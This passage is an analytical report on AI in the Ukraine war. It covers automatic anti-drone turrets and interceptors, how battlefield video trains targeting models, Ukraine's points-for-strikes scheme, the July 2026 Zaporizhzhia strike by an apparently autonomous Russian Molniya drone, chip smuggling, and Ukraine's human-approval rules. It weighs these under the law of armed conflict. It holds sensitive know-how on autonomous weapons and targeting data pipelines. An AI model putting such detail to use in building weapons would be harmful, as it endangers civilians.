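Sky Sentinel fits this precedent well, except that it fires over a city instead of the sea. Interceptor drones fit it less well because they fly tens of kilometres from their crews and depend on a radio link. But a person must approve each of a LITAVR's targets, which is stricter control than a warship crew has over Phalanx in automatic mode.

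### The remaining risks

Automatic defences have hit crewed aircraft before. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target, and the crew ejected safely. In 2003 the software in American Patriot batteries classified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq as missiles, and the batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

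Ukraine's sky is more crowded than either of those cases suggests, because fighters and helicopters hunt the same drones as the interceptors. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian interceptor drones demonstrated strong performance in January* (2026) credits army helicopters with 5,830 aerial targets. A helicopter flies at about the speed of an older Shahed, and a jet-powered Shahed can look more like a fighter on radar. A LITAVR pilot should recognise a helicopter on camera, but the operator of the one-click interceptor relies on the radar picture, and the only later check is the software's own recognition. Cherevashenko says Ukraine has integrated interceptor drone control into its wider air defence system, which should help if that system tracks every friendly aircraft.

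Friendly drones are harder to protect because there are so many of them. Kabachynskyi writes that any drone approaching a city is automatically a target for Sky Sentinel. Taken literally, that would include a Ukrainian interceptor chasing a Shahed, though losing a drone mostly costs money. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, are uneasy about autonomous weapons because false positives could lead to friendly fire.

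Falling debris and stray bullets are a danger to people on the ground. A Shahed carries a warhead of roughly 50 kg or more, which may still explode when it falls. Interceptors can meet Shaheds over open country, but ITC.ua gives Sky Sentinel's gun a range of only 1.5 km. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer, told NV that turrets destroy jet drones on their final approach, so the wreckage lands close to whatever the turrets are defending (*How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*, 2026).

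The law of armed conflict covers this risk, because Additional Protocol I counts defensive violence against an enemy as an attack. A commander must weigh the expected harm from debris against the advantage of stopping the drone. The choice is usually easy when a live Shahed is diving towards a block of flats. It is harder when the drone is one of the many decoys Russia mixes into its attacks, since shooting it down over a crowded district drops wreckage on people for little gain. A turret that cannot tell a decoy from a Shahed cannot account for that difference, though a human gunner with six seconds would probably do no better.

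The risk most specific to this technology is that crews could reuse it against people or vehicles. The Ministry of Defence describes the LITAVR as a weapon for both aerial and ground targets. Its guidance follows whatever the pilot marks, so a crew could send one at a truck without changing the software, though a person would still choose the truck.

A turret that fires by itself is more worrying, because its software decides when to fire. Sky Sentinel's software detects flying objects, and its makers would have to train it on different images before it could target soldiers, but the gun would need no change. A mechanical stop that kept the barrel pointing at the sky would be an obvious safeguard, but to hit FPV or fibre-optic drones a turret has to be able to fire almost horizontally, at the height where people are. UNITED24 says that the turrets in the Sumy region also help to destroy FPV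 drones, which often fly just above the ground. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones* (2026) describes another turret, in service with more than ten units, that also works against fibre-optic drones.

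## How battlefield video becomes targeting software

Recognition software such as Sky Sentinel's can detect only the kinds of objects its makers have trained it on. Ukraine's defence ministry believes that no other country has a collection of battlefield images like its own. In 2026 the ministry began letting companies and allied governments train software on that collection.

### From a strike video to a model on a drone

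When an FPV crew hits a Russian truck while a reconnaissance drone films from above, the crew uploads the video to DELTA. Ukrainian forces use this system to combine drone feeds, satellite images, sensor data and reports from the front into one shared picture. Specialists at Brave1, a state programme that connects soldiers with engineers and manufacturers, then check the hit. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) traces DELTA to Aerorozvidka, a military technology group that first developed it in 2015. A second store of battlefield data, OCHI, gathers video feeds from drone crews, according to Euromaidan Press.

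Before a verified video can be used for training, someone must select frames, draw a box around the truck in each one and label it. A neural network then predicts where the boxes are and what they contain, and the training program adjusts the network after each error. Developers test the network on frames it has not seen, then compress it to fit a drone's small computer. The drone films its own flights, and these videos, including those of trucks under new paint or netting that the network failed to recognise, can be used in the next round of training.

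CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets, because such models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. The companies collected footage from their own combat flights or from social media. The military could also select the relevant part of its data and let a company train a model on it in a protected environment. Developers encrypt the finished software so that Russian forces learn less from a captured drone.

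It is unclear how often the models change. The ministry calls the data "continuously updated" in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* (2026) but gives no schedule for retraining. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the innovation cycle at the front takes months, and sometimes weeks. A recognition model probably goes out of date about as fast, since Russian crews keep changing their camouflage.

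### Avengers and Brave1

The team behind DELTA developed Avengers, the state's own recognition software, which analyses drone video inside DELTA and highlights possible targets for the people watching. In August 2026 the ministry opened the underlying data to Ukrainian companies through a platform called Avengers Labs, which it describes in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Brave1 runs a separate training platform, the Dataroom, on software from the American company Palantir. The Dataroom began with visual and thermal images of Shaheds and other aerial targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

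| System | Purpose | Scale in 2026, by the ministry's figures |
|---|---|---|
| DELTA | Shared picture of the battlefield and record of strikes | 257,264 drone hits in October |
| Avengers | Detects targets in DELTA's video | More than 100,000 video streams a month |
| Avengers Labs | Companies train models on labelled frames | 5 million frames |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Companies train models, at first on aerial targets | More than 100 companies |
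| Brave1 Market | Units exchange points for equipment | More than 500,000 drones ordered |

Five million labelled frames would make only about 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Ukraine collected 228 years of drone video, or about 2 million hours, in 2024 alone. OCHI's founder gave Reuters the same number in December 2024 as the total since 2022, so the single-year figure is probably a mistake. Either way, the labelled frames are a tiny part of the footage. Labellers would not want every frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The ministry's frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, which means roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight.

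Collecting video has become the easy part of the work. Developers told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling good footage was among the slowest and most expensive parts.

### What the models still miss

The ministry reports that its software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, but it does not explain how it measured this, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The total number of targets presumably comes from people who watched the same video and counted. If so, it would omit any tank hidden too well for either the software or the people to notice. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which matter at least as much for civilians.

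The 70% figure comes from software that analyses video inside DELTA, much of it presumably from reconnaissance drones with decent cameras. A compressed model on an FPV drone has less computing power and a worse picture, so it will probably do worse.

Video collection has improved since 2025, when Bondar complained about footage from cheap analogue cameras. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) describes thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors feeding Avengers Labs. But a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press this spring that good sensors, especially thermal ones, were still expensive, and single-use drones will rarely carry them. A model trained on sharp images may therefore have to work with blurry ones.

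The software also still misses targets in 2026. The Unmanned Systems Forces officer who complained about this in the spring said developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, and that "our training models are not good right now". The ministry's 70% figure came a few months later and still means the software misses three targets in ten.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In a demonstration, a percentage appeared above each vehicle on his screen, higher for vehicles in the foreground. Such percentages are usually the model's confidence scores. A model can assign a 90% score to a wrong identification, so its accuracy has to be tested against known answers.

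Nothing published in 2026 suggests that the software can now tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The ministry lists "infantry" as a single category. More footage may not help much, because the person labelling a video often knows that the men in it are Russian from where the drone was flying or what the crew reported, and the footage itself doesn't contain that information. Inside DELTA, software could in principle compare an object's position with the known positions of both armies. A drone that has lost its link has only its camera and any map it carries, and a map of the front line cannot show which people behind the line are civilians.

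If many of the labelled frames come from strikes, the data are also skewed towards things that crews found and decided to attack. There would be fewer images of tanks that nobody spotted, and fewer of farm lorries and ambulances that pilots looked at and left alone. A recognition model needs many images of vehicles like those lorries and ambulances to learn what to ignore. The ministry lists only military objects in the data, though its list may be incomplete.

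### Points for confirmed strikes

Much of this footage reaches the ministry because units need it to earn equipment. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, a unit earns points for each Russian soldier it kills or incapacitates and each weapon or vehicle it destroys. It needs at least two videos to support a claim, according to The Washington Post (2026). It can spend its points on Brave1 Market, an online shop with more than 800 products, and the state pays the manufacturer, according to the ministry's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* (2026). More than 400 units take part, and Fedorov said in April that about 95% of drone units had enrolled, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*.

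Fedorov said in hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* that the ministry had launched the scheme to obtain real, verified information about strikes. The ministry recorded nearly 820,000 drone strikes in 2025, according to the President of Ukraine, and more than 2 million in 2026 by mid-November. Averre reports that the monthly count rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, because crews now miss out on drones if they don't report their strikes.

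The Washington Post reports that the point values are classified, but Fedorov has publicly given rough figures of about six points for killing a soldier and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher. For illustration, a drone with a 20% chance of killing a soldier earns 1.2 points on average. Sending it after a rocket launcher worth 50 points earns more on average if its chance of success exceeds 2.4%. The scheme can therefore make difficult missions worthwhile for a unit that is short of drones.

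Officials adjust the point values from week to week, according to Encompass' *A Brave1 for NATO* (2026). "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov said in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (2025). On 4 December 2026 the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for downing a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for downing a propeller-driven Shahed (Laichter, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, 2026). The higher reward seems a sensible use of the scheme, since jets made up most of the Shaheds that got through in October.

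Other changes are riskier for civilians. Gazeta Digital's *Como funciona o sistema da Ucrânia que pontua soldados*, citing Business Insider, reports that the scheme now encourages harder missions against barracks and trucks. The ministry also planned to tie points to the range of the strike. Both changes should help cut Russian supplies, but they reward crews for seeking targets on roads where trucks may also be delivering food to shops.

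The rewards for killing people are the hardest to defend. If killing a soldier earns a crew more than wounding him, the crew has a reason to strike a wounded man again, which the law forbids once he can no longer fight. Outsiders can't check whether kills earn more while the reward values are secret. Press reports in 2025 described a much larger reward for capturing a soldier with a drone's help, which would give crews a reason to accept a surrender.

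A points table probably motivates a drone crew less than Russian attacks on its friends do. The videos also leave a record of strikes that prosecutors could one day use, on a scale few armies have ever had. The record's value to prosecutors depends partly on whether the verifiers check that each target was lawful, and the published accounts describe them checking only that the drone hit it.

The scheme also affects the software. Crews go after the targets that earn the most, so the ministry receives more footage of those targets, and models trained on it should recognise them better. Raising the value of trucks this month may therefore improve next year's truck detector. Strikes that crews cannot film properly, in fog or inside a building, earn less and presumably contribute less to the data.

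### Opening the data to allies

Hunder (2026) reported in January, in *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, that Fedorov had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. The cabinet adopted the rules on 12 March, in Resolution No. 310. In April, Ukraine promised Germany access to data from DELTA. It signed a declaration with Britain on 24 August and a letter of intent with Denmark in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

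Resolution No. 310 protects the data fairly well. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, explains that participants may train and test models but may not extract or copy the ministry's data. Each company signs an agreement that covers the territory and period of use, confidentiality, monitoring and liability. Companies with links to Russia may not take part, nor may the defence authorities of states under certain EU arms restrictions. Exports need a permit.

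Britain was the first foreign country to get access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals. The companies work inside a secure perimeter, on data that Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect soldiers still fighting. In return, Britain offers its universities, researchers and technology companies. In March, Britain had also put £500,000 into a team of experts for an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, according to RBC-Ukraine.

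One of the first two British pilot projects uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases from, in the government's words, "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". The other develops low-power chips for drones and robots. Neither project is a weapon, but weapons may follow. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". The British ministry is especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications fail, which is when an operator can no longer stop an attack.

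These safeguards protect Ukraine's secrets, soldiers and commercial interests, but none of the terms in Asters' summary requires a person to approve the targets that a resulting model finds. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), which is not legally binding, commits the two countries to "safe, responsible" military AI and to joint assurance but does not mention human control of attacks. Individual licences could require human approval, and Britain has its own rules for its own forces, but neither would automatically apply if a company sold its product to a third country.

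A company can leave the raw footage in Kyiv and still take home the model trained on it. That model reflects Ukrainian labellers' decisions about what counts as a target, made in a war where almost every vehicle near the front is military. A British drone using it in another war would encounter different vehicles, and many more civilians if the fighting were in a city. Developers would have to retest the model there, and ideally add local pictures of things it must not attack to its training data.

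The ministry already describes two common uses for models trained on its data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase could cover a drone that waits for permission to attack or one that attacks without it, and the same trained model would work in both.

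## The drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded next to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city near the front in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. Ukrainian investigators believe that nobody was flying it and that its software chose the final aim point. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

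Most of the public evidence comes from an investigation that The New York Times published on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, reports that the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic teams, who had studied the remains of this drone and other Molniyas.

### The attack

Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since that morning, according to UNN's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). KP.ua's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) gave an early count of one woman killed and ten people hurt. RBC-Ukraine later reported two dead and nine hurt. The total was still eleven, so one of the wounded had probably died between the two reports. The third victim was probably also wounded first and died later.

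The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov (not the former defence minister), said that the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there, according to Holovne v Ukraini's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes a different account from The New York Times, in which operators launched the drone towards the station, but it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

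Both accounts may be right. The drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones in the attack exploded and others did not, so a second drone could have damaged the cars. Attributing the three deaths to one particular drone therefore depends on the investigators' reconstruction.

The attack did not surprise Ukraine's drone specialists. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that interceptor crews near Zaporizhzhia had shot down Molniyas with AI features in late June. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist then advising the defence minister, said that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, had attacked an important Ukrainian site. He called this "a bad sign" (Internetua's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026)). Two days later Zakharchenko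 (2026), in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia was using the drones there on a large scale and that ordinary drone detectors might not give early warning of them.

### The evidence for autonomy

Meduza lists several reasons why the investigators think the drones flew without an operator. The drones had no antennas for communicating with one, and none of the six was transmitting radio signals. Inside them, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision. Its memory was not encrypted, so the experts could examine the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

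Radio silence is strong evidence that there was no pilot, because an ordinary FPV drone has to transmit video all the way to the target. A pilot can fly a fibre-optic drone without radio, but that kind of drone carries a spool of cable, and nobody has reported finding one.

A drone without a pilot doesn't necessarily choose its own target. A missile that flies to stored coordinates and dives on a fixed point also has no pilot, and stored terrain images would help it get there. The computer is evidence only that the drone could have run recognition software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* likewise notes that the presence of such parts does not by itself confirm autonomy. The claim that software chose the aim point therefore depends mainly on the list of target types in the code.

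That list is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin. Nobody outside Ukraine has publicly confirmed what the code does. Both wrecks were of other drones, and the article contains no picture of the one that killed the three civilians. That drone exploded, so little may have been left to show.

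Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, which is a reason for caution. But Beskrestnov described a Molniya with the same features five days before the deaths, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the drone to explain them. Very likely, nobody was controlling the drone at the end of its flight. Its software was probably searching for a type of object instead of guiding it to a fixed point, though this is less certain.

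Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any Russian comment on the strike. Russian media had covered the drone beforehand, mostly by repeating Beskrestnov's statements. Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, presented his discovery on 1 July as a sign that Russian industry was making drones more effective and less vulnerable to jamming. Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) put the pilotless attack in its headline. In September Lenta.ru reported Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, as saying that Molniyas use AI to search for targets and hit them on their own. Because their source is a Ukrainian official, these articles do not corroborate the claim, though they suggest that Russian outlets do not find it embarrassing.

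### The human choice and the machine's choice

According to the Ukrainian experts, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, its software picks the final target, for example a propane tank, because it has been trained to recognise such tanks.

| Decision | Who or what made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of object to look for | The people who trained the software | Before the mission |
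| Which petrol station to attack | Russian operators or their commanders | Before launch |
| How to stay on course | Software comparing the ground with stored images | In flight |
| Where to strike, reportedly a propane tank | Software | On the final approach |
| Whether to call off the attack | Nobody could | After launch |

Some reports do not clearly distinguish between these decisions. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (OECD, 2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the drone independently selected the petrol station, which is the one choice the investigators attribute to people. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes deaths "without a human in the loop", which is accurate for the last part of the flight but leaves out the people who sent the drone to the petrol station.

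The American definition of an autonomous weapon and the similar Geneva wording both depend on who selects the target, so whether this drone qualifies depends on what the target was. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose an aim point on it, much as software in some cruise missiles picks out a part of a building. If it was the tank, the software selected it and the drone is an autonomous weapon.

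The second reading is more convincing if the software was searching for any object on its list. A person who marks a truck for a terminal-guidance drone has seen that truck, whereas the operators in this case had at most seen the station in an earlier image and could not have known which vehicles or people would be there when the drone arrived. Published accounts don't explain what the drone does if it finds no propane tank, or several. If it moves on to a car or a person, it can select from a much wider range of targets than the propane example suggests.

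"Fully autonomous" is still a misleading description, because people limited the search to one small place and decided what the software should recognise. The same objection applies to nearly every weapon called autonomous, including the anti-radiation missiles whose crews choose the area and the type of radar. "Autonomous in its final choice of target" would be more accurate and would acknowledge the operators' role.

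Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". His description fits the drone's final approach but fits the deaths less well. The three people who died were standing where the drone crashed, and as far as anyone knows, neither a person nor the software selected them.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

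Additional Protocol I places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, so the operators' choice of a petrol station is the obvious place to start. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A petrol station normally serves civilians. It may become a lawful target if an army refuels its vehicles there, but an attacker needs information about that particular station.

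Russia has not publicly provided any such information, and the pattern of attacks makes it harder to believe that it existed. Drones struck several petrol stations in the city on 6 July. Three days later, another drone attack on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station started a fire, killed one person and wounded three, UNN reported. The planners may have had intelligence about each station, but if they had decided to attack petrol stations in general, they would have broken the rule of distinction, whether a pilot or software guided the last 500 metres.

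Software can distinguish a propane tank from a car in camera images, but a tank that supplies an army looks the same as one that supplies taxis. If the station was a civilian object, no aim point the software chose could have made the strike lawful. If it was a military objective, hitting a tank instead of a pump would not by itself breach the rule of distinction.

The aim point matters more for proportionality. A Molniya carries a few kilograms of explosives, but a bursting gas tank can hurt people much further away. Whoever trained the software to look for propane tanks chose, in effect, to make the explosion larger without knowing who would be near any particular tank. Only the people launching the drone could weigh that harm, because they knew that the station was in a city and that there were apartment buildings beside the approach.

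They also had to make the judgement early. The exact length of the flight is not public, but a drone flying 30 km at 60 km/h, the cruising speed of Russia's similar V2U drone, would take half an hour, long enough for a queue of cars to form and disappear. A cautious planner would have had to assume that civilians were present throughout, and it is difficult to see what military advantage from one petrol station would have outweighed the risk to them.

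The clearest objection to the drone itself concerns precaution. Human Rights Watch points out that attackers must call off a strike once they learn that the target is civilian, but nobody could call off this one because the drone had no link to receive the order. The Molniya's operators gave up the ability to call off the strike at launch, whereas a pilot using a guidance module loses it only for the last seconds of the flight.

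The duty to choose means of attack that keep civilian harm low also counts against the planners. Russia could argue that Ukrainian jamming would have stopped a radio-controlled drone, but it had other versions of the Molniya, including one with satellite communications. It could also have used the pilotless version against an isolated depot instead of in a city. If jamming made it impossible to attack the station with a drone under human control, the commander could still have decided not to attack it.

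The crash into the building is also relevant to the duty to take precautions. A drone flying low between apartment blocks has to avoid walls as well as find its target, and software that recognises propane tanks does not necessarily do either well. Pilots also fly into buildings, and the law does not treat every technical failure as a crime. But Ukraine says that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If that is right, the people who planned the strike were using an experimental weapon over a populated area, where hitting a building was foreseeable and likely to kill someone. Evidence that such crashes were common would strengthen the case against the planners. It could also show that the drone cannot be reliably directed at a particular target, which would make it unlawful under Article 51.

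A human pilot might not have spared the three people either. In May 2025 a Lancet hit a moving minibus in Bilopillia, killing nine civilians, after a reconnaissance drone had found it (Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone blows up civilian shuttle bus, leaving nine dead* (2025)). A year later a pilot saw a funeral procession on his screen and steered his FPV drone into it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian operator saw funeral procession in Sumy on his screen* (2026). The same article reports that Ukrainian prosecutors' count of criminal proceedings over drone attacks rose from 2,427 in 2024 to 6,771 in 2025. That rise came before Russia began testing the AI-guided Molniya.

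Autonomous drones make it harder to establish what happened in a strike. A pilot's video can prove that he saw a bus, but a drone that sends no video leaves investigators with whatever survives the explosion. In this case they could read the computers only because nobody had encrypted them. Russia can easily start encrypting them, and investigators may then be able to show that a drone had no antenna, but not what it was programmed to find.

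### From the Lancet to the Molniya

Russia's earlier experiments with autonomous targeting did not go well. The Lancet, made by a company linked to the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov, received an automatic lock-on in 2023. In January 2024, a Lancet veered off an armoured vehicle and struck debris. By February, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Western experts were questioning whether the drone could reliably recognise objects.

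People still choose the Lancet's targets. In the usual sequence CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target and passes coordinates and images to the Lancet. An operator mentioned an AI feature called "Ira", which he said "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker sells for civilian drones. If that connection is right, the Lancet's guidance was developed from a tool for finding faults in energy infrastructure and spotting fires and floods.

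Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U drone in June 2025. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*, it uses a Jetson Orin computer to compare camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, and it can identify and attack targets without human intervention. Its recognition software reportedly uses YOLOv5, a free object detector from a family that many Ukrainian developers also use.

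At first the V2U also had a mobile-network connection through which a pilot could control it. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no means of outside communication. Without a modem, the drone has no communications link to jam, but a person can't intervene either. The V2U often flies in groups of six or seven, and the drones may recognise each other by painted markings on their wings. The Zaporizhzhia group was about the same size, though no one has shown that its drones coordinated.

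The V2U is also the main reason to question whether the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first of its kind. According to CSIS, in May 2025 seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, began circling and then attacked. Another automatically written database entry, the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), mentions attacks on groups of people, including at markets. The CSIS study refers to "resulting civilian casualties", which may mean that people were wounded rather than killed.

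These earlier cases are not well documented. The V2U probably still had a modem in May 2025, so an operator could have redirected the group. As late as July 2026, TechRadar noted that nobody outside Ukrainian intelligence had confirmed that the V2U was an AI-enabled weapon. Bondar's wording, the first *documented* civilian *deaths*, is therefore defensible. Autonomous drones may still have killed people before July 2026, since a drone without a pilot can kill somebody near the front without leaving witnesses or readable wreckage.

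The Molniya began as a much simpler weapon that volunteers and civilian engineers built in garages from foam, plywood and ordinary electronics. The first reports of its use at the front date from May 2024. The Russian government then financed mass production. CSIS puts its original price at about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. It also reports that Russia launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets. The early model flew 30 to 40 km and the Molniya-2 up to 80 km.

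All mass-produced Molniyas had terminal guidance by the time of the CSIS study, which used component data up to January 2026, but this guidance only tracked contrast and could not tell a tank from a tractor. The drones that Ukraine recovered around Zaporizhzhia reportedly recognised types of objects, did not need an operator to mark a target and had no antenna. Russia seems to have put the V2U's approach, including the same family of computer, into an airframe it already mass-produced.

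This happened quickly. Ukrainian specialists were describing V2U attacks in May 2025, test flights of the AI-guided Molniya began in May 2026, and the three civilians died two months later. Adding a board that costs a few hundred dollars could double the price of the cheapest Molniya, but the drone would still cost less than 2% as much as a Lancet. In occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

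### How the computers reach Russia

Jetson boards are made for robots, industrial cameras and similar products, and anyone can buy them in most countries. Calibre Defence points out that Western drone companies, including Helsing and Skydio, also use them. The first V2U reports had already shown one in a Russian weapon, and in 2025 UNITED24 Media described an upgraded Shahed with Nvidia hardware, though Ukrainian intelligence had not confirmed that it used AI to change its route.

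On 12 August 2026, less than two weeks before The New York Times published its investigation, Ukraine's military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Insider reports that markings dated the module to March 2025, three years after the United States and its allies imposed sweeping export restrictions. It therefore can't have been left over from before the invasion. Nvidia had closed its Russian offices in 2022, and this version of the Jetson went on sale the year after, according to OODA Loop. Ukrainian intelligence counted about 35 components in the missile that should have been subject to export controls.

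Nvidia denies selling the modules in Russia. It said used Jetsons are available through many resellers, that it cannot track products after sale, and that it will act if it finds a customer violating the controls. The explanation is plausible, though also convenient for the company. A distributor can lawfully sell a board to a robotics firm, which sells it to a trader in another country, who ships it to Russia. Perhaps only the last of these sales breaks the law, and by then the manufacturer may not know who owns the board.

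American officials have identified China and Hong Kong as the main transit points for restricted technology. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. These claims are compatible with CSIS's finding that Chinese companies make less than 9% of the AI-related components in recovered Russian drones, because CSIS counted manufacturers by the location of their headquarters. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory in its sample of 705 parts, which includes only electronics useful for AI. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* examined a whole drone and found that most of its components came from China.

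Nvidia chips have also reached Russia through India. CSIS cites reports from 2024 that Indian companies, including drug makers, had exported servers containing $300 million worth of the chips to Russia. Those servers could train recognition models, while the small Jetsons run the finished models on board a drone. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so the exports were legal there, but the United States has since sanctioned some of the companies.

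Keeping these small computer boards out of Russia would be very difficult because Russia needs so few of them. At the September 2025 launch rate, fitting one to every Molniya-2 would take about 26,400 boards a year. At $200 to $500 each, they would cost about $5 million to $13 million, and Russia could pay several times the normal price without making the drone expensive by military standards. A smuggler could carry a useful number of boards in a few suitcases.

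Tighter controls could still slow production and make smuggled boards less reliable, and sanctions on particular traders would force Russia to keep finding new ones. Russian developers could also switch to weaker processors, but CSIS notes that advanced software usually runs more slowly or less well on them. Worse hardware might reduce successful attacks by a drone that already flies into apartment buildings, but it might also cause more crashes in the wrong place.

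## Ukraine's rule of human approval and its tests of drones that choose targets

Ukraine's official position is that its forces keep a person in charge of every strike, whereas the people who sent a Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no way of calling it back. According to *Smart weapons*, a 2026 statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, and a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. But Ukraine has also tested drones that select targets themselves, and a Ukrainian drone maker says one such test killed Russian soldiers.

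### The official position and its legal force

Danylo Tsvok heads the Defence AI Centre, which the ministry set up in March 2026. In April he told the Associated Press that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy" (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). In July he said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a person still made the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*.

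No public law, order or weapons review requires human approval. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported in August that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". It does not name the rules, and also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rules cover only air defence or are internal orders. An unpublished order can still bind soldiers, but outsiders can't tell when a unit breaks it or when the ministry changes it.

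Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a non-binding white paper from the digital ministry (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The white paper aimed to comply with international law without limiting military AI. Bondar's study for CSIS also found that Ukrainian law and policy do not formally define autonomy, which would make any ban on "full autonomy" difficult to enforce.

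The general law of armed conflict binds Ukrainian drone crews. The defence minister's Order No. 164 of March 2017 sets out how the armed forces must apply it, but the order predates the AI-guided drones used in this war.

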